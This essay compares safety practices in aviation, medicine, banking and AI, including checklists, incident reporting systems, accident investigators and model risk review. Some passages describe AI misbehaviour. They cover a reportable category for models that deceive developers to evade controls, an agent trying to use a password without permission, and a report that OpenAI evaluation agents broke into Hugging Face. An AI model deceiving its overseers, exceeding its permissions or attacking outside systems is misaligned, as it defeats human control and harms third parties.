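James Rogers, an anaesthetist who also teaches flying, thinks medicine has borrowed too freely from aviation. In *Have we gone too far in translating ideas from aviation*, Rogers (2011) welcomed the WHO checklist in general but thought it confused briefings with checklists, which pilots keep separate. Pilots use a briefing to discuss what might go wrong, at a time when they have little else to do. A checklist is a rapid exchange in which one pilot reads an item and the other confirms it. In an operating theatre, the person who reads out an item often answers it too, which removes the cross-check. Two pilots who have never met can work together because their roles are fixed, while a theatre has more people, with different skills, who come and go.

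Patients also vary far more than aircraft. Pilots fly one or two types. An airline can cancel a flight because of bad weather or faulty equipment, but surgeons sometimes have to operate on a dying patient because waiting would be worse. Doctors see emergencies often and develop judgement from them, whereas most pilots meet serious ones only in a simulator. *Aviation and healthcare* adds that a flight usually lasts 1 to 10 hours with the same crew, while a patient may stay in hospital for weeks and have many changes of staff.

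Hyman, in *Another Look at Aviation as a Healthcare Model*, points out that pilots have a motive doctors lack, because they share the physical risk with their passengers. This may help explain why pilots accept close supervision. It is a weaker argument against crew resource management (CRM), because the captain at Tenerife shared that risk and still dismissed his flight engineer's question. CRM addresses misplaced confidence, which surgeons can have as easily as pilots.

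In *Have we gone too far in translating ideas from aviation*, Gaba (2011) replied to Rogers that the borrowing had worked well in specialties where the thinking resembles a pilot's, such as anaesthesia, surgery and emergency medicine. Staff there treat patients whose condition changes quickly, rely on a lot of technology, and have to diagnose and act at the same time. Gaba was not a neutral judge, because he helped to bring simulation into medicine, but he answers much of Rogers's objection. The steps for inserting a catheter cleanly are nearly the same for every patient, even though patients differ. The comparison is much less useful for a family doctor who follows a patient's vague symptoms over several years.

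Lewis (2011), in *Concepts from Aviation That Could Improve Patient Safety*, wanted hospitals to consider more of aviation's practices but to weigh the costs and benefits of each one separately, which is sounder than accepting or rejecting them all together.

The concern that a borrowed practice becomes a ritual is harder to answer, because the Ontario compliance figures and Levy's observations are consistent with it. In *Back to basics*, Clay-Williams and Colligan (2015) concluded from the conflicting results of large checklist programmes that checklists are not as simple or effective as their supporters had hoped. Ritual use can also do harm if managers see 99% compliance and assume that they have solved the problem. Culture can also limit what training achieves. *Aviation and healthcare* describes a six-day course on human error that hospital staff valued, but old habits and hierarchies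 stopped them from putting much of it into practice.

### Whether AI companies should work like aircraft carriers

Researchers use the term *high-reliability organisations* for groups that do complex, dangerous work with very few accidents. The classic examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. People concerned about AI safety have debated online whether companies that build the most capable AI models should adopt these organisations' practices.

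Supporters argue that a company whose models could cause a catastrophe needs staff who look for small failures, report them and defer to whoever knows most about the problem. They cite an American hospital group that reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over about nine years. The definition of such an event was vague, so this is weak evidence that the hospitals became that safe. The example is more useful as a guide to timing, because if changing a culture takes most of a decade, a company cannot wait to start until it has a dangerous model.

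Sceptics reply that checklists suit work people already understand, which AI research mostly is not. Hospitals and power plants repeat similar tasks and usually learn quickly when something goes wrong. An AI company may have no way to rehearse the failure it fears most. Burdensome rules that don't fit the work encourage what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people break a rule, nothing bad happens, and the breach becomes normal. One sceptic nevertheless made an exception for open reporting and parts of crew resource management, particularly having spare staff for sudden surges of work and juniors who are willing to contradict an expert.

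The sceptics are right about research into how a model might fail, since nobody can list the steps for discovering an unknown danger. But AI companies also do a lot of routine work, such as setting an agent's permissions, isolating a test system from the internet, or confirming that safeguards are on before a release. A checklist suits these tasks because they have known steps that a busy engineer can forget. To avoid Ontario's problem, a company would need to check the actual settings as well as the completed form.

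### Training doctors to question AI

*Taking Off with AI* (Bondi-Kelly, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, is the best-known attempt to use aviation's experience to find ways to regulate AI in healthcare. Ouyang's account from MIT, *Stratospheric safety standards*, describes three of the paper's proposals. Doctors would train to use AI tools roughly as pilots train to fly, staff who report unsafe tools would have limited protection from punishment, and an independent body would audit systems that malfunction.

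According to the paper, it takes about 15 years to become an airline captain, including a degree and time as a copilot. Doctors already train for about that long, so a more useful rule for medicine to borrow may be that pilots can fly only the types of aircraft they have trained on. Hospitals could require doctors to train on each AI tool before using it, although a doctor may use several, and a software update can change how a tool behaves overnight.

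Ong and colleagues propose simulator sessions in which the AI fails, so that doctors practise when to trust it, when to question it and when to override it. Hospitals would also occasionally withdraw the AI without warning to test whether staff can cope, and doctors would review their AI-supported decisions in structured debriefs. They base this on the simulator training that airlines must provide, which in the European Union amounts to 48 hours every three years. Medicine has no comparable requirement, and its simulator training is mostly ad hoc.

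Neither team tested these proposals in a trial. The nearest evidence for training with simulated failures comes from a laboratory study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), which trained engineering students to run a simulated plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not completely. General teaching about AI appears to offer limited protection. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Doctors who received some deliberately wrong advice from a language model scored 73% on written cases, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect the doctors.

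Even less evidence supports scripts for challenging a machine's advice. Fuzier, Izard and colleagues (2023), in *Safety in Healthcare*, think that cross-checks and reading instructions back can move readily from the cockpit to the operating theatre, but both depend on a second person. The two-challenge rule works because a colleague who hears a concern twice may look again at the patient. Challenging a sepsis score does not change it. A language model can reply, but it may give up a correct answer because the user objected, or repeat its mistake, as ChatGPT did when the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* asked whether a case was real.

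A useful script would therefore direct the doctor to evidence outside the model. Rogers recommends DODAR, a pilots' emergency routine that stands for diagnosis, options, decision, assign tasks and review. In the review step, pilots check whether their first assessment still fits the facts. A doctor using AI could state a diagnosis before seeing the model's, then check any disagreement against the patient and the test results. The two-challenge rule would still apply in its original form when a nurse thinks a doctor has accepted bad advice from a machine, because the nurse would be challenging a person, as CRM has always trained people to do.

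## Incident reporting and independent investigation, from aviation to medicine and AI

When a nurse stops a doctor from following a machine's bad advice, other hospitals can learn of the danger only if someone reports it. American airlines had the same problem in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002, recounts that United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

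The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of that crash. Medicine later copied parts of it, and lawmakers are now deciding what companies must report when AI goes wrong.

### How a report becomes an alert

The FAA started a reporting programme of its own in May 1975, but soon realised that people would hesitate to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. It asked NASA, which punishes nobody, to take over. The system opened in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to each report:

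1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation describes what happened. Their name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert.
3. Analysts group reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the reporter to ask questions.
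4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and removes anything that could identify the people involved.
5. The edited record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

The reporter therefore stays identifiable long enough to answer questions, which a fully anonymous system would not allow. The director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the programme had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports.

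NASA sends each alert to whoever can fix the problem, without identifying the reporter. Urgent hazards go out as bulletins and lesser ones as notices, and NASA discusses some of them with the FAA every month. It cannot order anyone to act. In 2023, it passed on a report that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA arranged to correct the charts. NASA has issued roughly one alert for every 280 reports. By April 2026, the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

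### What the reporter gets in return

Just culture needs a rule that people can rely on before they admit a mistake. American aviation has two such rules. One is a federal regulation, quoted in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021), that bars the FAA from using a report made to NASA, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. The exceptions are accidents and crimes, which people are not supposed to report to NASA.

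The FAA may still learn of the same mistake from another source, such as radar. In that case it can record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

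These terms offer less protection than the word "immunity" suggests. A pilot who knowingly breaks a rule gets no waiver, and even an honest pilot can end up with a violation on record. AOPA, the aircraft owners' association, credits James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator at the time, with winning a "significant bureaucratic battle" for the incentive.

Airlines run similar programmes for their own staff under agreements with the FAA and the unions. Staff may tell their employer about local problems that they would not report nationally, and the airline can act quickly. But NASA warned that fear of liability can distort what staff admit, and that a company may suppress information that makes it look bad. Unless the airline shares its reports, other airlines cannot learn from them, as happened before the TWA crash. Airlines therefore agreed to send reports from most of these programmes to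 NASA. Since 2007 an FAA programme run by the non-profit MITRE has also pooled reports and flight data from many airlines, with the airlines' identities removed.

### Accident investigators and the courts

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. Congress created it inside the Transportation Department in 1966 and made it fully independent with a 1974 law. Its investigations may have to criticise the regulator, and Congress declared that no agency could do that properly unless it was "totally separate and independent". The NTSB can subpoena evidence but cannot fine anyone or order changes.

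Title 49 of the U.S. Code also bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Lawyers can get an unpublished cockpit recording only if a judge first listens to it in private and decides that a fair trial requires it, and the judge must then restrict who else hears it. Victims' families can still sue, but they must prove their case with other evidence. NTSB regulations allow that evidence to include the investigators' factual reports.

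The collision near Washington on 29 January 2025 shows why an independent investigator is useful. An Army helicopter struck an airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. In her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) described how the FAA had missed the danger. FAA rules required annual reviews of helicopter routes, but the agency could not document any for the Washington area. A helicopter flying at the maximum permitted height over the river's eastern shore could pass only about 75 feet below an airliner approaching one of the runways.

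The FAA had data on how often helicopters and commercial aircraft came close to each other near the airport. Michigan Public (2025) reported 15,214 such occasions between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Homendy said the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. Gizmodo reported from the NTSB's hearing that reviewers had looked at near-collisions one by one, so they did not see that the incidents were concentrated in particular places. Controllers and helicopter operators had also warned about the conflict. The NTSB included the failure to review the available data in its official statement of probable cause.

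After the deaths, the NTSB made two urgent recommendations on 11 March 2025, and the FAA removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts only three days later. The FAA's later safety analysis of helicopter routes at American airports left out Reagan National.

### What the reports can and cannot measure

A count of voluntary reports is a poor measure of safety because it also depends on who chooses to report. In February 2026 NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics. Pilots have more reason to file, since they can easily break a rule that carries a penalty, so the difference does not show that maintenance is safer than flying. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based only on the number of reports. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter operators, says that its pooled reports show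 where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed.

NASA accepts that the number of accidents the ASRS has prevented is unknowable. But it credits the reports with contributing to several rules and practices, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential crew activity during critical phases of flight.

### The transfer to medicine

The American Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 adopted aviation's idea of protecting reports, but not its practice of sending them to a single trusted body. A hospital may send reports and analyses to one of many *patient safety organisations*. The health department lists these organisations, which study errors across their members. The law keeps this material confidential and out of most lawsuits, but it does not waive penalties for the doctor or nurse who made the mistake.

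The limits of the protection are also uncertain. State law requires hospitals to keep some records of harm, and the supreme courts of Kentucky (2014) and Florida (2017) ruled that a hospital could not hide such records by treating them as protected reports. The rulings seem right, since patients would otherwise lose a kind of evidence that existed before the federal law, but they may lead hospital lawyers to advise staff to write down less.

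Participation is voluntary. The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent later harm, though this is the hospitals' own opinion. In 2012, the same office found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Staff often did not think of the harm as something to report.

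Fear of punishment is another obstacle to reporting. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, overrode warnings on an automated drug cabinet and gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. The patient died. Vaught admitted the mistake at once, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Aviation's reporting scheme would not have covered a fatal error either. But nurses who have heard of the case may also keep quiet about near misses, such as noticing the wrong drug before injecting it, and those are the incidents hospitals most need to hear about.

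England set up its National Reporting and Learning System in 2003, after a government report, *An Organisation with a Memory* (2000), presented aviation as a model. By the late 2010s the system was receiving about two million reports a year, nearly twenty times as many as NASA received in 2023. The Learn from Patient Safety Events service fully replaced the system in 2024.

### Why more reports did not mean more learning

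In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae argued that health services had copied the most visible part of aviation's system, collecting reports, but neglected the work that should follow. Health services encouraged staff to report almost everything and took rising numbers as a sign of progress. Airline safety teams, which Macrae had studied, care more about reports that reveal something new or surprising. A report prompts them to investigate, bring together the people who can make a change, and check that the change has happened.

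Two analysts can read every report that NASA receives, but nobody could do that with England's two million. National staff concentrated on the cases that reporters had marked as severe harm or death. Howell and colleagues (2015) studied nearly six million English reports and found that around 70% described no harm, so most near misses got little national attention. A system that sorts by harm will tend to miss a new danger until it has hurt someone. Howell and colleagues also cautioned against using the reports to compare how safe hospitals are.

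Hospitals also tended to send reports back to the ward that had filed them. A nurse manager can remind staff to check a label but cannot redesign a drug maker's packaging. NASA, by contrast, sends its alerts to the organisation that controls the hazard.

*How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies and found some evidence that reporting had changed procedures, but little that it had improved patients' outcomes.

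The clearest success is a much narrower British scheme that collects reports of serious reactions to blood transfusions. Its reports showed that a dangerous lung injury often followed transfusions of plasma from women, who can develop harmful antibodies during pregnancy. From late 2003 the blood services used men's plasma where they could. Chapman and colleagues (2009) found that probable cases caused by fresh frozen plasma fell from 15.5 to 3.2 per million units. There was no control group, but the fall came where it would be expected if antibodies in women's plasma were the cause. The scheme had a precise definition, experts who examined each case, and a few blood services able to change the supply for the whole country, all of which general hospital reporting usually lacks.

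### England's health safety investigators

England also copied aviation's model of an independent accident investigator. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch began work in 2017 under Keith Conradi, who had run Britain's air accident investigation body. At first it had no legal power to demand evidence or guarantee witnesses confidentiality. In October 2023 it became the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which can enter premises, take documents and require people to answer questions. What they say stays confidential unless the High Court orders disclosure, and the body does not assign blame. Organisations that receive its recommendations must respond but do not have to follow them.

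This is one of the closest copies of aviation practice, but it may not last in that form. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving the body's work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and can prosecute hospitals, and ministers accepted this. Too many organisations tell hospitals what to do, and the move was meant to reduce the number. But witnesses may be less candid with a branch of the regulator, and investigators may find it harder to criticise their own employer. The Washington collision was partly the FAA's failure, and an investigator inside the agency would have been badly placed to establish that.

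### What AI companies must report

Laws on AI incidents mostly put the duty on companies:

| Law | Events covered | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
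| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 2 August 2025 |
| California, most powerful models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, most powerful models | Serious safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

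The dates for high-risk systems reflect the July 2026 amendment, which postponed the rules for them. Under the Act, the company that supplied the system must itself investigate the incident. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes until it has told the authorities. This rule is valuable because a company can overwrite a model or delete its logs much more easily than an airline can hide wreckage.

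These duties resemble an airline's obligation to notify the authorities of an accident. They are not much like the ASRS, because the company reports to a government that may penalise it, and most reportable events have already done harm. California comes closest to covering near misses. One of its four categories covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Another covers loss of control, but only when it causes death or injury. The state keeps the reports out of public records and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

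Incidents can also go unreported when one company develops a model and another uses it. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model is in the most powerful class if its training used more than a set amount of computation. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a model's abilities increasingly depend on how companies use it after training, for example by giving it tools and a lasting memory. A failure may therefore occur in a customer's system, where the developer cannot see it, and the customer must report it only if its own use counts as high-risk.

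Voluntary databases such as the AI Incident Database fill some of the gap by gathering cases from news reports and public submissions. They help show what has gone wrong in public, but journalists seldom hear of failures that a safeguard caught.

### Near misses and the reasons to hide them

Aviation can define a near miss in feet because the distance between two aircraft can be measured. Language models constantly make harmless errors, and a register of every wrong answer would repeat the English hospitals' mistake. A more workable definition for AI would be an output or action that would probably have caused serious harm if one remaining safeguard, or luck, had not stopped it. For example, a pharmacist might catch a model's tenfold overdose, or an engineer might find that an agent tried to use a password without permission and failed only because the account had expired. A model's failure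 on a test designed to make it fail would not count unless the model also got past the controls around the test.

Companies have several reasons to keep such events to themselves. A report could become evidence in a lawsuit, alarm investors or help a competitor. It might reveal a weakness to attackers before the company has fixed it. If the event harmed no one outside the company, outsiders are unlikely to find out about it.

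The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues for separating the reporting of AI incidents from liability, as aviation does. A company could use this protection to hide its failures, and Fujitsu's undisclosed Horizon faults show how that can harm people who need the evidence. Rules like aviation's could limit the danger by keeping the report itself out of court while leaving the underlying logs and messages available to anyone entitled to them. The waiver of penalties would apply to individual employees who report honest mistakes. A large AI company has a weaker claim to such leniency because it has lawyers and can bear a fine, whereas a pilot who admits a mistake risks losing a personal licence.

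### A register of AI incidents in finance

In finance, the most developed proposal would make regulators responsible for reporting incidents. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, searched existing AI databases in December 2024 and found that they lacked several algorithmic trading incidents that the press or regulators had already reported. Firms report failures to their regulators in confidence, partly because publicity could unsettle the market or help others trade against them.

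Under the proposal, regulators around the world would enter significant incidents in a semi-public register with 15 standard fields. An incident would qualify if AI-driven trades moved a price by more than 5%, or pushed volume more than 20% away from its 30-day average. To protect firms, the register would give percentages instead of amounts and leave out dates and times.

Leaving out the time is a serious weakness, because a regulator could not use the register to check whether prices in Tokyo and New York fell in the same hour. Gupta and colleagues open with such a case, the plunge in Japanese and American shares on 5 August 2024, which an International Monetary Fund official thought AI-driven trading might have influenced. Regulators could keep the exact times among themselves and publish only the year.

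The thresholds would also exclude a runaway order that a firm's limits blocked before it reached the market. Yet elsewhere in the paper, Gupta and colleagues suggest that regulators should require reports of such near misses, for example when an algorithm's output approaches a prohibited limit. They tested the design on 2,999 invented incidents modelled on real ones. Software could sort these records, but any patterns it found may come from the assumptions used to invent the incidents.

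### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

AI had no established incident investigator in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

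On 26 August OpenAI published its account of the attack, and METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published theirs, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The outside reports meant the public did not have to rely only on the company's account. They came within seven weeks of the attack, whereas the NTSB took about a year to investigate the Washington collision. But neither organisation could compel anyone to hand over records or answer questions, so they could see private evidence only if the companies that held it agreed. METR called its own investigation "brief".

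Public bodies have stronger powers, though none has the NTSB's role:

| Body | Involvement | Power to demand evidence |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | Published outside reports | None |
| US Senate | Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe in September | Committees can issue subpoenas |
| Federal Trade Commission | Industry-wide probe of AI companies, not limited to this incident | Can compel documents and testimony, mainly to enforce consumer and competition law |
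| European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act | Can demand documents and impose fines, but only since 2 August 2026 |

A Senate inquiry is public and political, and the Federal Trade Commission can take a company to court. An engineer at OpenAI who had made a mistake would have good reason to consult a lawyer before talking to either. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can also compel testimony, but it cannot punish the witness.

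The United States previously had a computer security body that more closely resembled the NTSB. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, brought together officials and company experts to study major incidents, and in 2024 it published a sharply critical report on a breach at Microsoft. It too lacked subpoena power, and some members worked for companies with an interest in the results. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025, eighteen months before the attack on Hugging Face.

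## Independent model checking, from banks to hospitals and AI developers

Banks try to catch a model's errors both before and after they start using it, through *model risk management*, in which people who did not build the model test it and can restrict its use. Some hospitals now review their algorithms in a similar way, and lawmakers and AI companies are planning outside audits of the most capable AI models. In the best-known failure of model review at a bank, JPMorgan's "London Whale" loss of 2012, the bank put a faulty model through its review process and still approved it.

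### What American regulators asked of banks

For 15 years the standard text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance covered methods that use statistical, economic or similar theories to turn data into numerical estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A model can do harm because it is wrong, or because it is sound but people use it for a purpose it doesn't suit.

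Under SR 11-7, a bank should do four main things:

1. **Keep an inventory.** The bank lists every model in use, in development or recently retired, with its purpose, any restrictions and the people responsible. A variant that needs its own validation gets its own entry.
2. **Review conceptual soundness.** Before the bank uses a model, reviewers examine its theory, data and assumptions. They compare it with alternatives and change the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps.
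3. **Test outcomes.** Staff compare the model's estimates with what later happened, using a period that the developers did not use to build it. Banks call this *back-testing*.
4. **Monitor the model in use.** Staff check that the data and code are still correct and that the model suits current conditions. The bank reviews each model at least once a year.

Staff also record how often people override a model. If overrides regularly improve the results, the model probably needs revision. A court system could apply the same test to its risk scores.

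All this depends on what the regulators called *effective challenge*, meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Reviewers need the technical skill to find a problem, enough standing in the bank to make others act on it, and an incentive to raise it. They should generally not be the model's developers or users, or have a stake in whether it passes. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that a model's users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

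Banks that buy a model should still validate their own use of it. If the seller keeps the code secret, the bank can vary the inputs, compare the output with other models and check the results against its own experience. Regulators examined how well banks did this, but did not approve most models themselves.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In early 2012 its London traders, one of them nicknamed the London Whale, built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank lost about $6.2 billion on these positions.

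One of the bank's main controls was *value-at-risk* (VaR), here an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5 trading days in 100. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and helped push the whole bank over its own limit. The office was already pressing for approval of a new VaR model that gave lower figures. An analyst who had never built a VaR model had developed the new one. The bank's model review group approved it at the end of January, and the lower figures brought the office back under its limit.

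JPMorgan's task force reported in January 2013 that the model reviewers seemed to have rushed under pressure and might have been more willing to overlook flaws. According to CFO, an internal group found that the calculations ran on spreadsheets and were "error prone", but the bank never automated them.

The most famous flaw was in how a spreadsheet measured daily changes. It subtracted the old rate from the new one, then divided by the sum of the two rates instead of their average. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, every change came out at half its true size. For example, suppose a rate moves from 100 to 110, then to 99 and 104:

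| Day | Rate | Change | Divided by the average (correct) | Divided by the sum (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | | |
| 2 | 110 | +10 | +9.5% | +4.8% |
| 3 | 99 | −11 | −10.5% | −5.3% |
| 4 | 104 | +5 | +4.9% | +2.5% |
| Volatility (standard deviation) | | | 10.5% | 5.3% |

In a simple model, 95% VaR is about 1.645 times the volatility times the position size. For a $100 million position that moves in line with this rate, the correct VaR is $17.3 million and the mistaken one is $8.6 million. Using the mistaken figure, a trader with a fixed VaR limit could hold a position twice as large.

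Outcome testing can expose an error like this quite quickly. If daily results follow a normal distribution, losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR on one day in 20, but they would exceed a figure half that size on about one day in five. Over 60 trading days, the bank would expect about 12 losses above the halved figure, compared with 3 above the correct one. JPMorgan had done only limited back-testing before it approved the model.

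The error may not explain the whole fall in the estimates. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the office's VaR for the first quarter of 2012 was $67 million under the new method and $129 million under the old one. The old figure is nearly twice the new one, but for the first quarter of 2011 both methods gave $60 million. Either other differences between the models mattered too, or the bank had not properly recalculated the earlier figure. A reviewer who compared the models only on the 2011 figures would have found nothing wrong.

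The regulators issued SR 11-7 nine months before JPMorgan approved the model. SR 11-7 warned that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk", and told banks to investigate when two models disagreed and to limit the use of models with significant known defects. JPMorgan's reviewers evidently had some of the necessary skill, since they noticed operational weaknesses, but they lacked the standing or the incentive to delay a model that the business wanted. CFO reports that some of the office's risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge it, and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) admitted that the bank's scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio's growing complexity.

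Even a correct VaR might not have stopped the traders, because managers had explained away other breaches. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the office had breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012.

### How the guidance changed in 2026

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its own version, *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), in 2023. It took effect in May 2024.

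| | United States, 2011 | United States, 2026 | United Kingdom, SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All banks under the two agencies, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with assets over $30 billion | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital |
| What counts as a model | Methods with numerical output | Complex methods with numerical output, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules | Methods with numerical or qualitative output |
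| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval | Periodic, depending on the model's importance |
| Person responsible | Board and senior managers | Clear roles, which each bank decides | A named senior manager |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | No exclusion and no separate regime |

The American agencies kept the inventory, outcome testing and effective challenge, but described them as sound or common practice. They wrote that supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for failing to follow the guidance, though the agencies can still act if poor model management makes a bank unsafe or breaks the law. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* contrasts the old guidance, which was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, with the new guidance, which takes account of the risk of not using models at all.

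There is a good case for relaxing the demands on small banks and minor models, because reviewing trivial models leaves less time for important ones. The weaker treatment of spreadsheets is harder to defend. The agencies dropped the 2011 warning and the detailed advice on checking code, and excluded "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets" from the definition of a model. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model because it rested on statistical theory, but a bank could treat the spreadsheet that fed it, where the mistake occurred, as mere arithmetic.

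The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose suitable controls. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future". The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

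Meanwhile, supervisors were using existing frameworks in June, including model risk management, to question banks about generative AI, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October they were asking whether banks could trace an AI agent's decisions and shut the agent down.

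On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for supervising banks' use of AI and autonomous agents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says examiners should focus mainly on what a system can do, how freely it acts and whether the people overseeing it can intervene in practice. A simple agent that moves customers' money may need more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that drafts internal documents. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions. The framework creates no new requirements, so American banks face detailed questions about generative AI with no fixed standard for judging their answers.

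The British definition in SS1/23 can cover a language model that summarises a loan application, which even the 2011 American definition would have excluded because the model produces text. Having a named senior manager also makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked the model. However, nobody has shown that British banks suffer fewer model failures as a result.

### Inventories and review in hospitals

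Some hospitals have built similar systems. Duke Health in North Carolina has registered its clinical algorithms since January 2021, and a committee reviews each one as it moves from development through silent testing to general use. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) reported that the committee was managing 52 models. At Stanford Health Care, a team assesses whether proposed AI tools are fair, useful and reliable. Callahan and colleagues (2024) described six such assessments, after which two of the tools had moved on to planning and implementation. This doesn't prove that the reviewers chose well, though it would be more worrying if every proposal had gone through.

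There is little sign that these hospitals drew on banking. Bedoya and colleagues presented Duke's system as combining regulatory good practice with management of a model over its whole life, which suggests that medical-device regulation was the more likely influence. The resemblance to SR 11-7 is therefore more an analogy than a transfer. Banks and hospitals both had many models and no complete list of them, and they could easily have arrived at the same solution independently.

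Hospitals could still borrow from banks, particularly the rule on purchased models. A hospital that buys a sepsis alert is in much the same position as a bank that buys a credit model whose code it can't see. SR 11-7 made the bank responsible for testing its own use of the model and for planning what to do if the seller stopped supporting it. American hospitals that rely on models from the supplier of their electronic records have no equivalent duty that supervisors regularly examine. In a national survey published in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

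In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on governance, local checks and continued monitoring of AI tools. Accreditation could eventually do for hospitals what bank examinations do for banks. A small hospital would still need outside reviewers with enough standing to tell the head of a department that a popular tool does not work.

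### Plans to audit AI developers

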